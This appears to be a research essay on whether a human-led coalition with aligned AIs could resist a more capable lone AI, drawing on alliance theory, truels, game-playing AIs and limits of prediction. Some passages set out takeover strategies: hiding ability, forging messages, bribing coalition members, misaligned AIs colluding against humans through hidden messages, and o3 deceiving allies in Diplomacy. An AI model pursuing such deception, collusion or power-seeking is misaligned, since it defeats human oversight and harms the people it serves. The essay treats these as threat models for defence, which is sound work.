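| 1, 2, 2 | A with either B or C |
| 4, 3, 2 | C with either A or B |
| 3, 2, 1 or 2, 1, 1 | A with either B or C |
| 3, 1, 1 or 4, 2, 1 | None |

If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 2, B could join A, but A would then dominate B. If B joins C instead, they are equals and together outweigh A. This is the only row in which the two weaker members are sure to combine against the strongest. When A is exactly as strong as B and C combined, they can block A but not control it, so each would rather be A's partner. When A is stronger than both together, they gain nothing by combining, and A needs neither of them.

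Suppose again that the lone AI counts as κ ordinary groups and the coalition has 99. If κ is above 99, Caplow's theory predicts that no coalition will form. If κ is 9 and two rival governments each control half the coalition's resources, each government counts as about 49 groups and the AI is the weakest of the three. This matches the row with strengths of 1, 2 and 2, where the theory predicts that each government would rather have the AI as a junior partner than the other government as an equal. A lone AI might therefore do best by staying small and useful to both governments.

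### The balance of power among states

Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* quotes Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of the balance of power, as writing that in international politics "success leads to failure". Waltz expected that when one state became too strong, others would resist by copying its methods and forming alliances against it.

Europe fits this theory well, since its states defeated one would-be conqueror after another, but other regions fit it less well. Oxford University Press's *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) describes a survey of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years, which found that balance and dominance by one power were about equally common. Most systems moved towards dominance over time. In China, one of the Warring States had conquered all the others by 221 BC, and the region never returned to a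 lasting contest between many states.

States seem to react to what a strong power wants as well as to how strong it is. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied five centuries of alliances and found that great powers often combined against the leading land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. More states allied with the leading sea power than against it. They argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want their rivals' territory. Similarly, an AI that sold cheap services might attract partners, while an equally capable AI that seized data centres would attract enemies.

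In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin (2024) examined three ancient systems, each with exactly three great powers, and concluded that the two weaker ones usually opposed the strongest. The details of one case, third-century China, are less encouraging for a coalition. Wei had about 35 million people, Wu about 9.5 million and Shu about 5.5 million. When Shu attacked Wei in 219, Wu took the opportunity to seize Shu's eastern lands. Wu and Shu later became allies and held Wei off for decades, but their joint campaigns achieved little. Wei invaded Shu in 263, and Shu surrendered the next year despite Wu's diversionary attacks. Wu fell in 280.

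In the eastern Mediterranean, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire were both hostile to Egypt, the strongest of the three, but Macedon repeatedly left the fighting to the Seleucids. In Motin's third case, from sixth-century China, the two weaker states never openly allied, although they fought each other less than they fought the strongest one. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, especially since Motin left out several systems that other scholars count as having three powers.

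### The three-way duel

The strongest party can attract attacks even when its opponents have made no agreement. In a well-known puzzle, A hits the target with every shot, B with 80% of shots and C with 50%. They draw lots for the order, then take turns shooting until only one is alive. *The Truel* works out what each should do.

A and B should fire at each other, since each would rather face C at the end. C should fire into the air while both rivals are alive, because if C killed one, the other would shoot next with C as the only target. By waiting, C gets the first shot at whoever survives. If they shoot in the order C, A, B, C survives 50% of the time by firing into the air, 31% by firing at A and 25% by firing at B.

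To find everyone's chances, start from the final duel, in which C always shoots first. Against A, C wins half the time, because A never misses the return shot. Against B, C wins with probability *w*, where

$$w = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac15 \cdot w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \tfrac59$$

The first term is the chance that C hits at once. The second is the chance that both miss, which returns them to the start.

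C wastes the early shots, so the odds depend only on whether A or B shoots first, and each is equally likely to. If A does, it kills B, and then A and C each win half the time. If B does, there is a 4/5 chance that it kills A and C faces B, and a 1/5 chance that it misses, A kills B, and C faces A. C's chance of winning in this second case is 4/5 × 5/9 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 49/90.

| | A survives | B survives | C survives |
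|---|---|---|---|
| A shoots before B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B shoots before A | 1/10 | 16/45 | 49/90 |
| Average | 30% | 18% | 52% |

C, the worst shot, is the most likely to survive, but partly at B's expense. Grinshpan's *A three–way duel* gives survival chances of 24%, 31% and 45% for the same A, B and C, which are the results if C always fires at A while all three are alive. C's help would therefore raise B's chance by 13 percentage points but lower C's own by 7.

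If chance picks a new shooter before every shot, C should join B in firing at A instead of staying out of the fight. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, explains that this is because killing A no longer guarantees B the next shot. A makes the first hit with probability 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.5), or 43%, and then beats C with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, so A survives only 29% of the time. *Distribution of winners in truel games* gives B 34.8% and C 36.2%, which puts the shooters' chances in reverse order of skill.

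In both versions, everyone knows how well the others shoot, and no shooter is faster than the rest. A lone AI would try to change both conditions by hiding its ability and acting faster than its opponents. If A could fire the first two shots, A would always win.

### What pulls a coalition apart

Free riding is the simplest problem. Suppose every dollar spent on defence saves the coalition $20, spread evenly over 99 equal members. The member who spends it gets back only about 20 cents, so a selfish member contributes nothing, even though everyone would be better off if all paid. A member that owned a quarter of the coalition's wealth would get back $5, so it would pay. The economist Mancur Olson concluded that large allies carry more than their share of the burden while small ones free ride. A coalition dominated by a few big companies or governments may therefore defend itself better than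 one with many small members.

Distrust between allies can also strengthen a coalition. In Niou and Zeigler's model in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, allies who are also rivals commit more resources in advance and free ride less, which makes them more likely to win. The weaker allies commit a larger share of their resources than the stronger ones do, contrary to Olson's result.

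The allies may also worry about which of them will be strongest afterwards. Motin gives an example in which A has 9 points of power, B has 6 and C has 3, and the winners divide the loser's points roughly in proportion to their own strength. If C helps A destroy B, A ends with 13 points and C with 5. If C helps B destroy A, B ends with 12 and C with 6. C does better by opposing A, the strongest, but B still ends with twice C's power.

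Fear of such an ally can prevent cooperation from starting. Byun (2021), in *Regional security cooperation against hegemonic threats*, uses the experience of France and West Germany after the Second World War to argue that states facing a common threat cooperate less when one partner is much stronger. This can offset the advantage of having a few big members. If one company owned half the coalition's computing power, it would have good reason to pay for defence, but the other members might refuse to give its AI the access it needed to defend them.

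An excluded party can also offer a coalition member a better deal. Suppose three people divide $100 by majority vote, and two of them agree to take $50 each. The third can offer one of them $60 and keep $40. The person now left out can then make a better offer, and so on, because two of the three would always prefer some other division. A lone AI could use money, inventions or stolen secrets to make such offers to the coalition's members, one at a time. Members would have reason to doubt that the AI would keep its promises once it no longer needed their help, but it could largely avoid this problem by paying in advance.

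In the 1920s, Stalin defeated his rivals in the Soviet leadership by allying with some of them against others. He first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky. He then joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to remove Kamenev and Zinoviev, while Trotsky stayed out of the dispute. After expelling Trotsky from the country in 1929, Stalin turned on his three remaining allies. By then no single rival was strong enough to stop him, although all six together probably could have done so at the start.

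Deception can break a coalition even if nobody accepts a bribe. Suppose a member gains 10 if it resists and the others join in, loses 30 if it resists alone, and gets 0 if it stays out. Resisting is worthwhile only if the member is more than 75% sure that the others will resist too. A few forged messages that lower its confidence from 80% to 70% are enough to make it stay out, even though it still thinks the others will probably resist.

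### AIs that have to choose allies

Researchers at DeepMind found the same problem in AI systems that learn by trial and error. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) defines an alliance dilemma as a situation in which two players would gain by cooperating against a third, but each is tempted to betray the other or fears being betrayed. The researchers generated 1,000 random games with three players and two possible actions, and 54% contained such a dilemma.

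In one simple game, three players each choose between two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets a third of the prize. If one differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others split the prize. Suppose one player always makes the same choice. The other two could each get half by both switching to the opposite action, but a player who switched alone would get nothing. When those two were learning agents, they settled for a third each by copying the fixed player, unless they started out allied. Members of a coalition could get stuck in the same way if the first to resist the smarter AI risked facing it alone.

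Hughes and colleagues then tested a game in which three players each start with five chips. On each turn, a player gives a chip to someone else or throws it away, and whoever finishes with the most chips wins. Two players who exchange chips can shut out the third, but each does even better by accepting chips and giving none back. Agents that learned independently threw everything away, producing a three-way draw. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that always returned gifts, its partner learned to cooperate.

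The agents could also form alliances once they had binding contracts. When two agents could sign contracts and a third could not, the two consistently tied for first place. Penalties for breaking a contract worked too, though agents gave fewer gifts than when the game itself enforced the promise. At first the agents learned to avoid contracts because they kept breaking them and being penalized, so the researchers had to force some agreements during training. A coalition may therefore need working rules and penalties before a crisis begins. A lone AI made of copies with the same goals would need them much less.

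The board game Diplomacy is a richer test because seven players negotiate in private and the rules don't make them keep their word. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, played 40 online games against people. To do well, it had to persuade them to work with it. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

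In 2025 the media company Every had leading language models play Diplomacy against one another. OpenAI's o3 did best, largely because it deceived its allies, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only other model to win. In one game, Gemini was close to victory when o3 organised a coalition against it. o3 won over Gemini's ally, Claude Opus 4, by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. The coalition stopped Gemini, but o3 then betrayed and eliminated Claude and went on to win. When only one player can win, Diplomacy exaggerates the danger that allies will betray each other, because every alliance eventually has to end that way. Members of a real coalition could all survive.

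AIs that faithfully serve different people can interfere with each other even without deception. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This suggests that aligning each AI with its own user is not enough to keep a coalition united. A single shared agent would solve the problem only if rival governments agreed to trust it.

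### Whether weaker AIs would join the stronger one

The coalition's AIs could also abandon the people they serve. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers a world where people hope to stay safe by setting several misaligned AIs of similar ability against each other. It argues that the AIs would probably ally against humans even if they had no loyalty to each other.

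Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict the others and cooperate without communicating. They might also inspect each other's code, then build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. People could not join such an agreement if they could not write down their values or check that the successor shared them. The AIs might also hide messages in ordinary text. Christiano had a similar worry about unaligned AIs that could agree on an exact compromise.

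The essay calls these reasons plausible but unnecessary. It argues from common sense that powerful parties talk to each other faster and in more detail than to weaker ones. In its example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The colonisers hate each other more than the tribe, but they meet constantly and understand each other's hints. Each learns of the tribe's scheme and can make the other a better offer, so they divide the land. People who bargained with AIs would be in the tribe's position, because the AIs could exchange many rounds of offers before a person had answered once.

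This argument holds only if the AIs are unaligned, communicate with each other much better than people can with any of them, and gain more by dividing humanity's resources than by helping to protect them. The comparison with children governing sociopaths also assumed that every adult was disloyal. If some of the AIs are aligned, people have negotiators who can talk as fast as the other AIs and don't want to exclude humans. In a related objection, a commenter on the essay predicts that partially aligned AIs would gather around humanity's interests, as the Allies gathered around democracy in the Second World War, and that the unaligned AIs would form a rival coalition.

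METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated without being told to. This does not establish which side such agents would take in a struggle for control.

Even an unaligned AI has reasons to fear a stronger one. If their goals conflict, the stronger AI's victory may be as bad for the weaker AI as it is for humans. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the first sufficiently powerful AI that seeks power would want to attack every potential rival as soon as it could. In their model, it succeeds in disabling a later AI if

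$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

where the lag is how far the later AI's development trails the first one's. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, and a rival appears 15 days later and needs 3 days to build its defences, the rival is ready in time. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the rival does not yet exist when the attack comes. A weaker AI's fear of the leader is useful to humans only in the first case, where it has time to look for allies.

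Humans could offer the weaker AI something, since they own most of the computers and power stations. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and think people might do the same among AIs. But the stronger AI can also make an offer, such as a fixed share of everything it wins. The weaker AI should doubt that offer unless it can verify the stronger AI's intentions or keep enough power to punish a betrayal. According to the essay, each AI might try to sabotage the joint successor for its own benefit, but they would probably overcome this.

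The weaker AIs are more likely to join the leader if AIs can make promises that other AIs can verify and humans cannot. Humans can improve their position by making promises that an AI can verify, for example by putting computing power under the control of a court or another third party that neither side can overrule. They would have to set this up before they needed it, while they still controlled the resources they were offering.

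## Skill ceilings and the falling value of extra thinking

A coalition needs less unity in contests where a brilliant player can hardly do better than a competent one. In noughts and crosses, for example, a child who learns to complete a line, block the opponent's lines and watch for double threats soon plays perfectly, and then no opponent can do better than draw. A clever opponent can still easily beat a child who plays carelessly.

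The ceiling in draughts is much higher, but the best humans came close to it. In 1992 the world champion, Marion Tinsley, won four games against the program Chinook, lost two and drew 33. In 2007 Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, announced that his team had solved the game, using computers that had worked on it with breaks since 1989. The result is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a superintelligence could not beat a program that follows this solution.

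Nobody has solved chess, but stronger players draw more often. The Spectator Australia (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the 1886 world title match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Draws are even more common in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use chess programs. According to the American correspondence league CCLA, draws rose from 75% of games in the 25th world final to 93% in the 30th. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he had only two more wins than losses, and that one win came from a clerical error.

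The field's high skill ceiling did not help one competitor in that final, who fell short of it and lost 13 of 16 games. The other 120 games produced at most four wins.

The best chess programs draw 80–90% of their games against each other from balanced openings. To reduce draws, the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship choose openings that leave one side close to winning (Chessdom, *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book*, 2025). Even with selected openings, the Season 27 finalists drew 47% of their games (*Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025).

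### What a doubling of thinking time buys

Chess programs also give good measurements of the value of extra thinking, because testers can double a program's time and change nothing else. *Time odds matches*, a set of experiments from 2021, had each of 11 programs play against itself with twice as much time on one side. The table shows how many rating points the extra time added for five of the programs.

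| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws at 8 against 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 53% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |

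Individual figures are rough, but the gains clearly shrink as programs get stronger and, for most programs, as they think longer. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, found the same pattern in a small neural network. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches per move added 469 points, and the next two tenfold increases added 189 and 137.

These gains also supply something that the Tullock contest lacked, which is a measured value for the exponent *r*, the strength with which results depend on resources. If a doubling adds *g* rating points, then

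$$r = \frac{g}{400\log_{10}2} \approx \frac{g}{120}$$

For Fruit, *r* is about 1, so doubling the thinking time doubles the ratio of points scored. For Stockfish 14, *r* falls from about 0.3 at the first doubling to 0.2 at the last. With an exponent of 0.2, a side with 99 times as much thinking time would outscore an equally skilled opponent by only about 2.5 to 1, mostly through draws. So the coalition's extra resources also lose much of their value near the ceiling.

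Better thinking can replace a lot of extra thinking. *Useful data*, a page of test results from Stockfish's developers, compares version 17 with version 14, which is three years older. To play equally well, version 14 needs about six times as long in fast games and about 16 times as long in games six times slower. A side with 99 times the computing power would have enough to make up either difference.

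The same tests show how a ceiling hides a difference in skill. With equal time and balanced openings, version 17 leads the older version by 108 points in fast games but only 72 in slow ones. With openings that favour one side, it leads by about 164 points at both speeds. The older version can hold a balanced position but has much more trouble defending a worse one.

### Training and thinking in Hex

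A side can use computing power to train a better player or to let an existing player think for longer. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained players modelled on AlphaZero for boards from 3×3 to 9×9. With ten times as much computation in training, a player could perform equally well using about one-fifteenth as much during play.

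Hex has no draws, and the first player can always win with perfect play. Jones's players gained about 500 rating points for every tenfold increase in training computation until they came close to perfect play, where the gains stopped. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed to reach that point by about seven. A slightly larger contest can therefore have a ceiling that takes much more computation to reach.

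Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off in language models when they gave a small model extra computation while it answered maths questions. On questions the model could sometimes solve without it, the extra computation could let it outperform a model 14 times its size. On the hardest questions, further training helped more. A coalition with plenty of hardware but a weaker model could close part of the gap by having the model think longer, though probably not on the problems furthest beyond the model's reach.

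### Felten's argument from chess

If extra thinking brings smaller and smaller gains, the lone AI may be unable to pull far ahead by redesigning itself. The computer scientist Ed Felten argued this in January 2018 in posts for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. He observed that chess programs' ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially.

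Felten was answering the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued that a machine smarter than any human could design a better machine, leading "unquestionably" to an intelligence explosion. Felten thought it plausible that machine design resembles chess. Suppose the speed at which intelligence *I* grows is proportional to its logarithm:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto \log I$$

Intelligence then grows roughly as *t* log *t*, only slightly faster than linear growth. If the speed were proportional to *I* itself, growth would be exponential. Felten argued that people who expect an explosion had to justify their assumption, though he did not claim to know which assumption is right. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

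One weakness of the chess comparison is that ratings are already on a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. At 50 points a year, the historical rate that Felten gives, a player gains 1,500 points in 30 years, which turns an even contest into odds of more than 5,000 to 1.

Felten replied to this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He wrote that any measure that grows in a straight line can become exponential on another scale, so the question is which scale is natural. He preferred ratings because chess officials divide players into classes of equal width in points. That may be a sensible way to describe chess skill, but what matters for a coalition is whether it wins, and for that purpose a difference of 1,500 points is enormous on any scale.

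Felten also predicted that ratings would level off within a few years as programs approached perfect play. A program that makes one mistake every 100 moves plays half of its 50-move games perfectly. It would score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so its rating could be at most about 200 points lower. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3,600. The slowdown came later than Felten expected. On the longest time setting listed by the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 209 points between February 2018 and October 2021, then 59 by January 2026. Part of that slowdown probably reflects draws rather than a lack of progress, because version 17's lead is much larger when games start from unbalanced openings.

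### Small advantages that add up

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that an AI seldom needs an exact answer to the hardest version of a problem. The AI can accept a good approximation, or change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they mark the floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people. Branwen is responding to critics who conclude that superintelligence would change little, because many problems become so much harder as they grow that a far more intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger ones.

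Branwen also points out that small advantages accumulate. By the Elo formula, the program Komodo would have scored 94% against Carlsen at his peak. If every game had a winner, it would have won about 99.8% of five-game matches. Evolution is a broader example. Humans, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet, even though extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but is not 11 times as good at anything obvious.

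Small improvements help with long plans in the same way. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the longest plan it has an even chance of completing without an error grows from about 69 steps to 693.

Branwen's reply is a good answer to the claim that greater intelligence would hardly matter, but it does not remove skill ceilings, because an advantage has to exist before it can accumulate. In noughts and crosses, for example, Komodo could play Carlsen a thousand times and never win.

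### Whether human ability is near the ceiling

People cannot tell how close they are to a skill ceiling from their results against each other. Carlsen and his challengers drew more than three-quarters of their slow world title games, yet his peak rating of about 2,882 is roughly 700 points below Regan's estimate for perfect play. Equal players may draw because neither can exploit the other's mistakes. A better test is to give one side much more time or help and see whether it wins more often. Even that test can miss a strategy that neither side has thought of, like the trick that let amateurs beat superhuman Go programs.

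In mathematics, results from 2026 showed that the best humans had been well below the skill ceiling. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found that OpenAI's proof relied on a completely new mathematical code and called the construction "alien craziness". Another result answered a question that Aaronson had helped pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected.

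In November, Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checked proof, according to Aaronson in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP≠VNP, which researchers had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic's result was slightly stronger.

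Humans were not always far behind. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof. People can also build on an idea once they have seen it. In May an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts had shared Erdős's intuition for eight decades, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model's arrangement had about *n* to the power 1 + 10⁻³⁸ such pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014, according to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026). A coalition could improve on a lone AI's methods in the same way if it survived their first use.

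Thinking is unusually productive in mathematics, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. In other sciences, researchers often have to wait for data. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but could not confirm it until 2012, after they had built a collider powerful enough to produce it. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug improves five-year survival has to wait five years or rely on an earlier sign that may be misleading. Felten noted that decades of exponential growth in computing power had brought only modest gains in health. A smarter scientist would choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

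Luck also limits the value of skill. Branwen writes that beating the stock market by 1% a year is worth a fortune, which is true over a long enough time. But suppose an investor beats the market by 1% a year on average, and the result in a given year is typically ten percentage points above or below that average. The investor does worse than the market in 46% of years, and still has about a 31% chance of being behind after 25 years. An AI that needs quick profits to pay for its hardware might run out of money before its advantage produces them.

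In a few practical fields, existing methods are already close to the best possible. Branwen mentions a route through 1,904,711 cities that researchers had shown by 2007 to be within 0.0474% of the shortest. No intelligence could shorten that route by more than that, though real deliveries also involve strikes, storms and customers who change their minds.

### Choosing contests near the ceiling

The coalition is safest in contests where it already plays near the ceiling. It has to bring every important member up to that level, because a superior opponent can still easily beat the weakest. It also has to defend early, because a company that finds an intruder in half its network is like the older Stockfish in an unfavourable opening, where the opponent's extra skill matters much more. Even a defence close to the ceiling will fail against enough attempts, so the coalition must also be able to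 survive a failure.

The lone AI will prefer contests with distant or unknown skill ceilings, such as inventing weapons, finding new kinds of software flaw or persuading people. The coalition can sometimes replace these with simpler contests. A better persuader has an almost unlimited advantage if a bank releases large sums whenever a manager finds a telephone call convincing, but a much smaller one if two officers must meet in person and follow a fixed checklist. titotal used the same approach against Stockfish, exchanging pieces until too few remained for superior skill to matter.

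## Chaos and uncertainty that no intelligence can remove

A contest can also have a low skill ceiling because it is too hard for anyone. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) contrasts games like noughts and crosses, which people already play almost perfectly, with tasks that even a superintelligence would do badly. Its main examples involve predicting chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until nobody can tell what will happen next. If conflicts depend heavily on such systems, the lone AI might gain little from thinking far better than the coalition.

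### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly this happens in a simplified pinball machine. Three round posts form a triangle. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm and is at least *L* = 5 cm from the next. The ball rolls without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player tries to keep it between the posts for as long as possible.

Imagine launching the ball twice in the same direction, along paths a tiny distance *d* apart. The two paths meet the curved post at slightly different points, so the ball bounces off in slightly different directions. The angle between the two new paths is at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time the ball has travelled the distance *L* to the next post, the paths are at least 2*L*/*R* times as far apart as before, which is a factor of 5 with these measurements. After *N* bounces, the gap is at least

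$$d_N = \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N d = 5^N d$$

If the paths start one atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, they are 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a post, so if one path hits the middle of a post, the other misses it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the ball's starting position much more precisely without making its speed less certain. Heninger concludes that a superintelligence with better cameras might beat people at predicting the eighth bounce, but that nobody can predict beyond the twelfth.

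Quanta Magazine (2025) describes chaos as uncertainty that spreads from the last digits of a number toward the first. In this machine, ten bounces remove about seven digits of precision, so predicting ten more bounces requires a starting measurement ten million times as precise.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

The general formula for the prediction horizon is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

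Here *T* is how far ahead a forecast stays useful, δ is the error in the starting measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The formula assumes that errors grow exponentially, so an error δ becomes δ × e^(λ*t*) after time *t*. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives *T*.

Suppose forecast errors double every two days. A measurement 1,000 times as precise allows about ten more doublings before the forecast fails, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That adds about 20 days to the forecast. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20.

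*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tested how long predictions stay useful under a simple chaotic rule, in which each second's value is the previous value squared, minus 1.9. With an initial error of one ten-billionth, predictions were useful for 49 seconds. Making the error a million times smaller extended this to 74 seconds.

The coalition's greater resources also extend its forecasts only logarithmically. If it has 99 times as many sensors as its opponent and their errors are independent, averaging makes its measurements about ten times as precise. When forecast errors double every two days, that precision extends the forecast by less than a week.

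Even this may be too optimistic for some systems. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days, but errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small swirls of air inside a cloud double faster still. A more detailed forecast therefore removes some errors but leaves others that grow faster.

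Suppose a forecast is good for seven days, and each halving of the smallest distance it represents adds half as much time as the halving before. The horizon is then

$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

however many times the forecaster halves the distance. In the formula above, λ gets larger as δ gets smaller. Better measurement then has a finite limit instead of a slowly growing return.

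### The limit for weather

Most estimates of the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather are around two weeks. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran a physics-based model with smaller and smaller errors in its starting conditions. Reducing the errors helped steadily until they were about a tenth of their present size, then helped less and less. By the study's measure, the forecast horizon levelled off at 12–13 days.

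Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute that limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on past weather, to make forecasts for 2020 after the fact. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The best of these forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days on average. Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in small swirls and clouds may only weakly affect large weather patterns.

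Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method needs to know the later weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models and found that none reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way, so they trust conventional models more on this question. Two weeks remains the better-supported figure, but it is less certain than it seemed a few years ago.

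*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the AI models' behaviour. The models' training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn how those motions affect large weather patterns on average without taking on their fast-growing errors. Ignoring detail can therefore improve a forecast. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour at a time, whose errors grow more realistically, does so for only 2.0 days.

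The same paper cites an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data. Current AI models do it with about 40 years of data. The estimate was based on finding a past day almost identical to today, whereas AI models learn general patterns. Anyone who argues that a prediction is impossible has to rule out every method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

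Hurricane forecasting is another example. In *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), who both worked at the US National Hurricane Center, pointed out that improvements in predicting storms' paths seemed to have slowed or stopped. According to NOAA's *On the limits of tropical cyclone track prediction*, they considered whether the limit of predictability "is near or has already been reached".

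Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model whose three-day forecasts of a storm's path and strength are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. Cangialosi co-authored the research. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would go to the western Florida Panhandle.

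Human specialists still make the official forecast. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, the center's Dan Brown says that a single model's predictions can change wildly from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models to trust for each storm and combine them.

These results support both sides of the argument about intelligence. Experts had underestimated how much forecasts could improve, yet a decade's worth of progress extended them by only one day. Whether an extra day matters depends on how it is used, but it can be enough time to evacuate a town.

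### Predicting people

Human lives are also hard to predict, though chaos may not be the reason. In the Fragile Families Challenge, reported by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six measures of how children and their families were doing when the children were 15. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected since the child's birth, and many used machine learning. The best entries predicted only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and much less in the other four measures. They were barely better than a simple model that used four facts.

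The data covered only about 4,000 families and could easily have missed what mattered most, such as a helpful teacher or a parent's new job. An AI that read everyone's messages would know much more. The challenge therefore shows that clever analysis cannot replace missing information, but leaves open how predictable people would be to someone who had it.

World events are somewhat easier to forecast than individual lives. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language models on its ongoing test. Because the models were improving quickly, the institute expected them to catch up in about a year. Even if they do, it would remain unclear how much more accurate than the best humans an AI could become.

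The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence is more useful for short-term goals than for long-term ones, where the best anyone can do is follow rules of thumb. As AI Impacts explains, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI running a company might do no better than a human chief executive who uses AI advisers for shorter tasks. That would help a coalition led by humans. But the Swedish data are weak evidence, because voters and company boards choose leaders for many reasons besides how well they plan.

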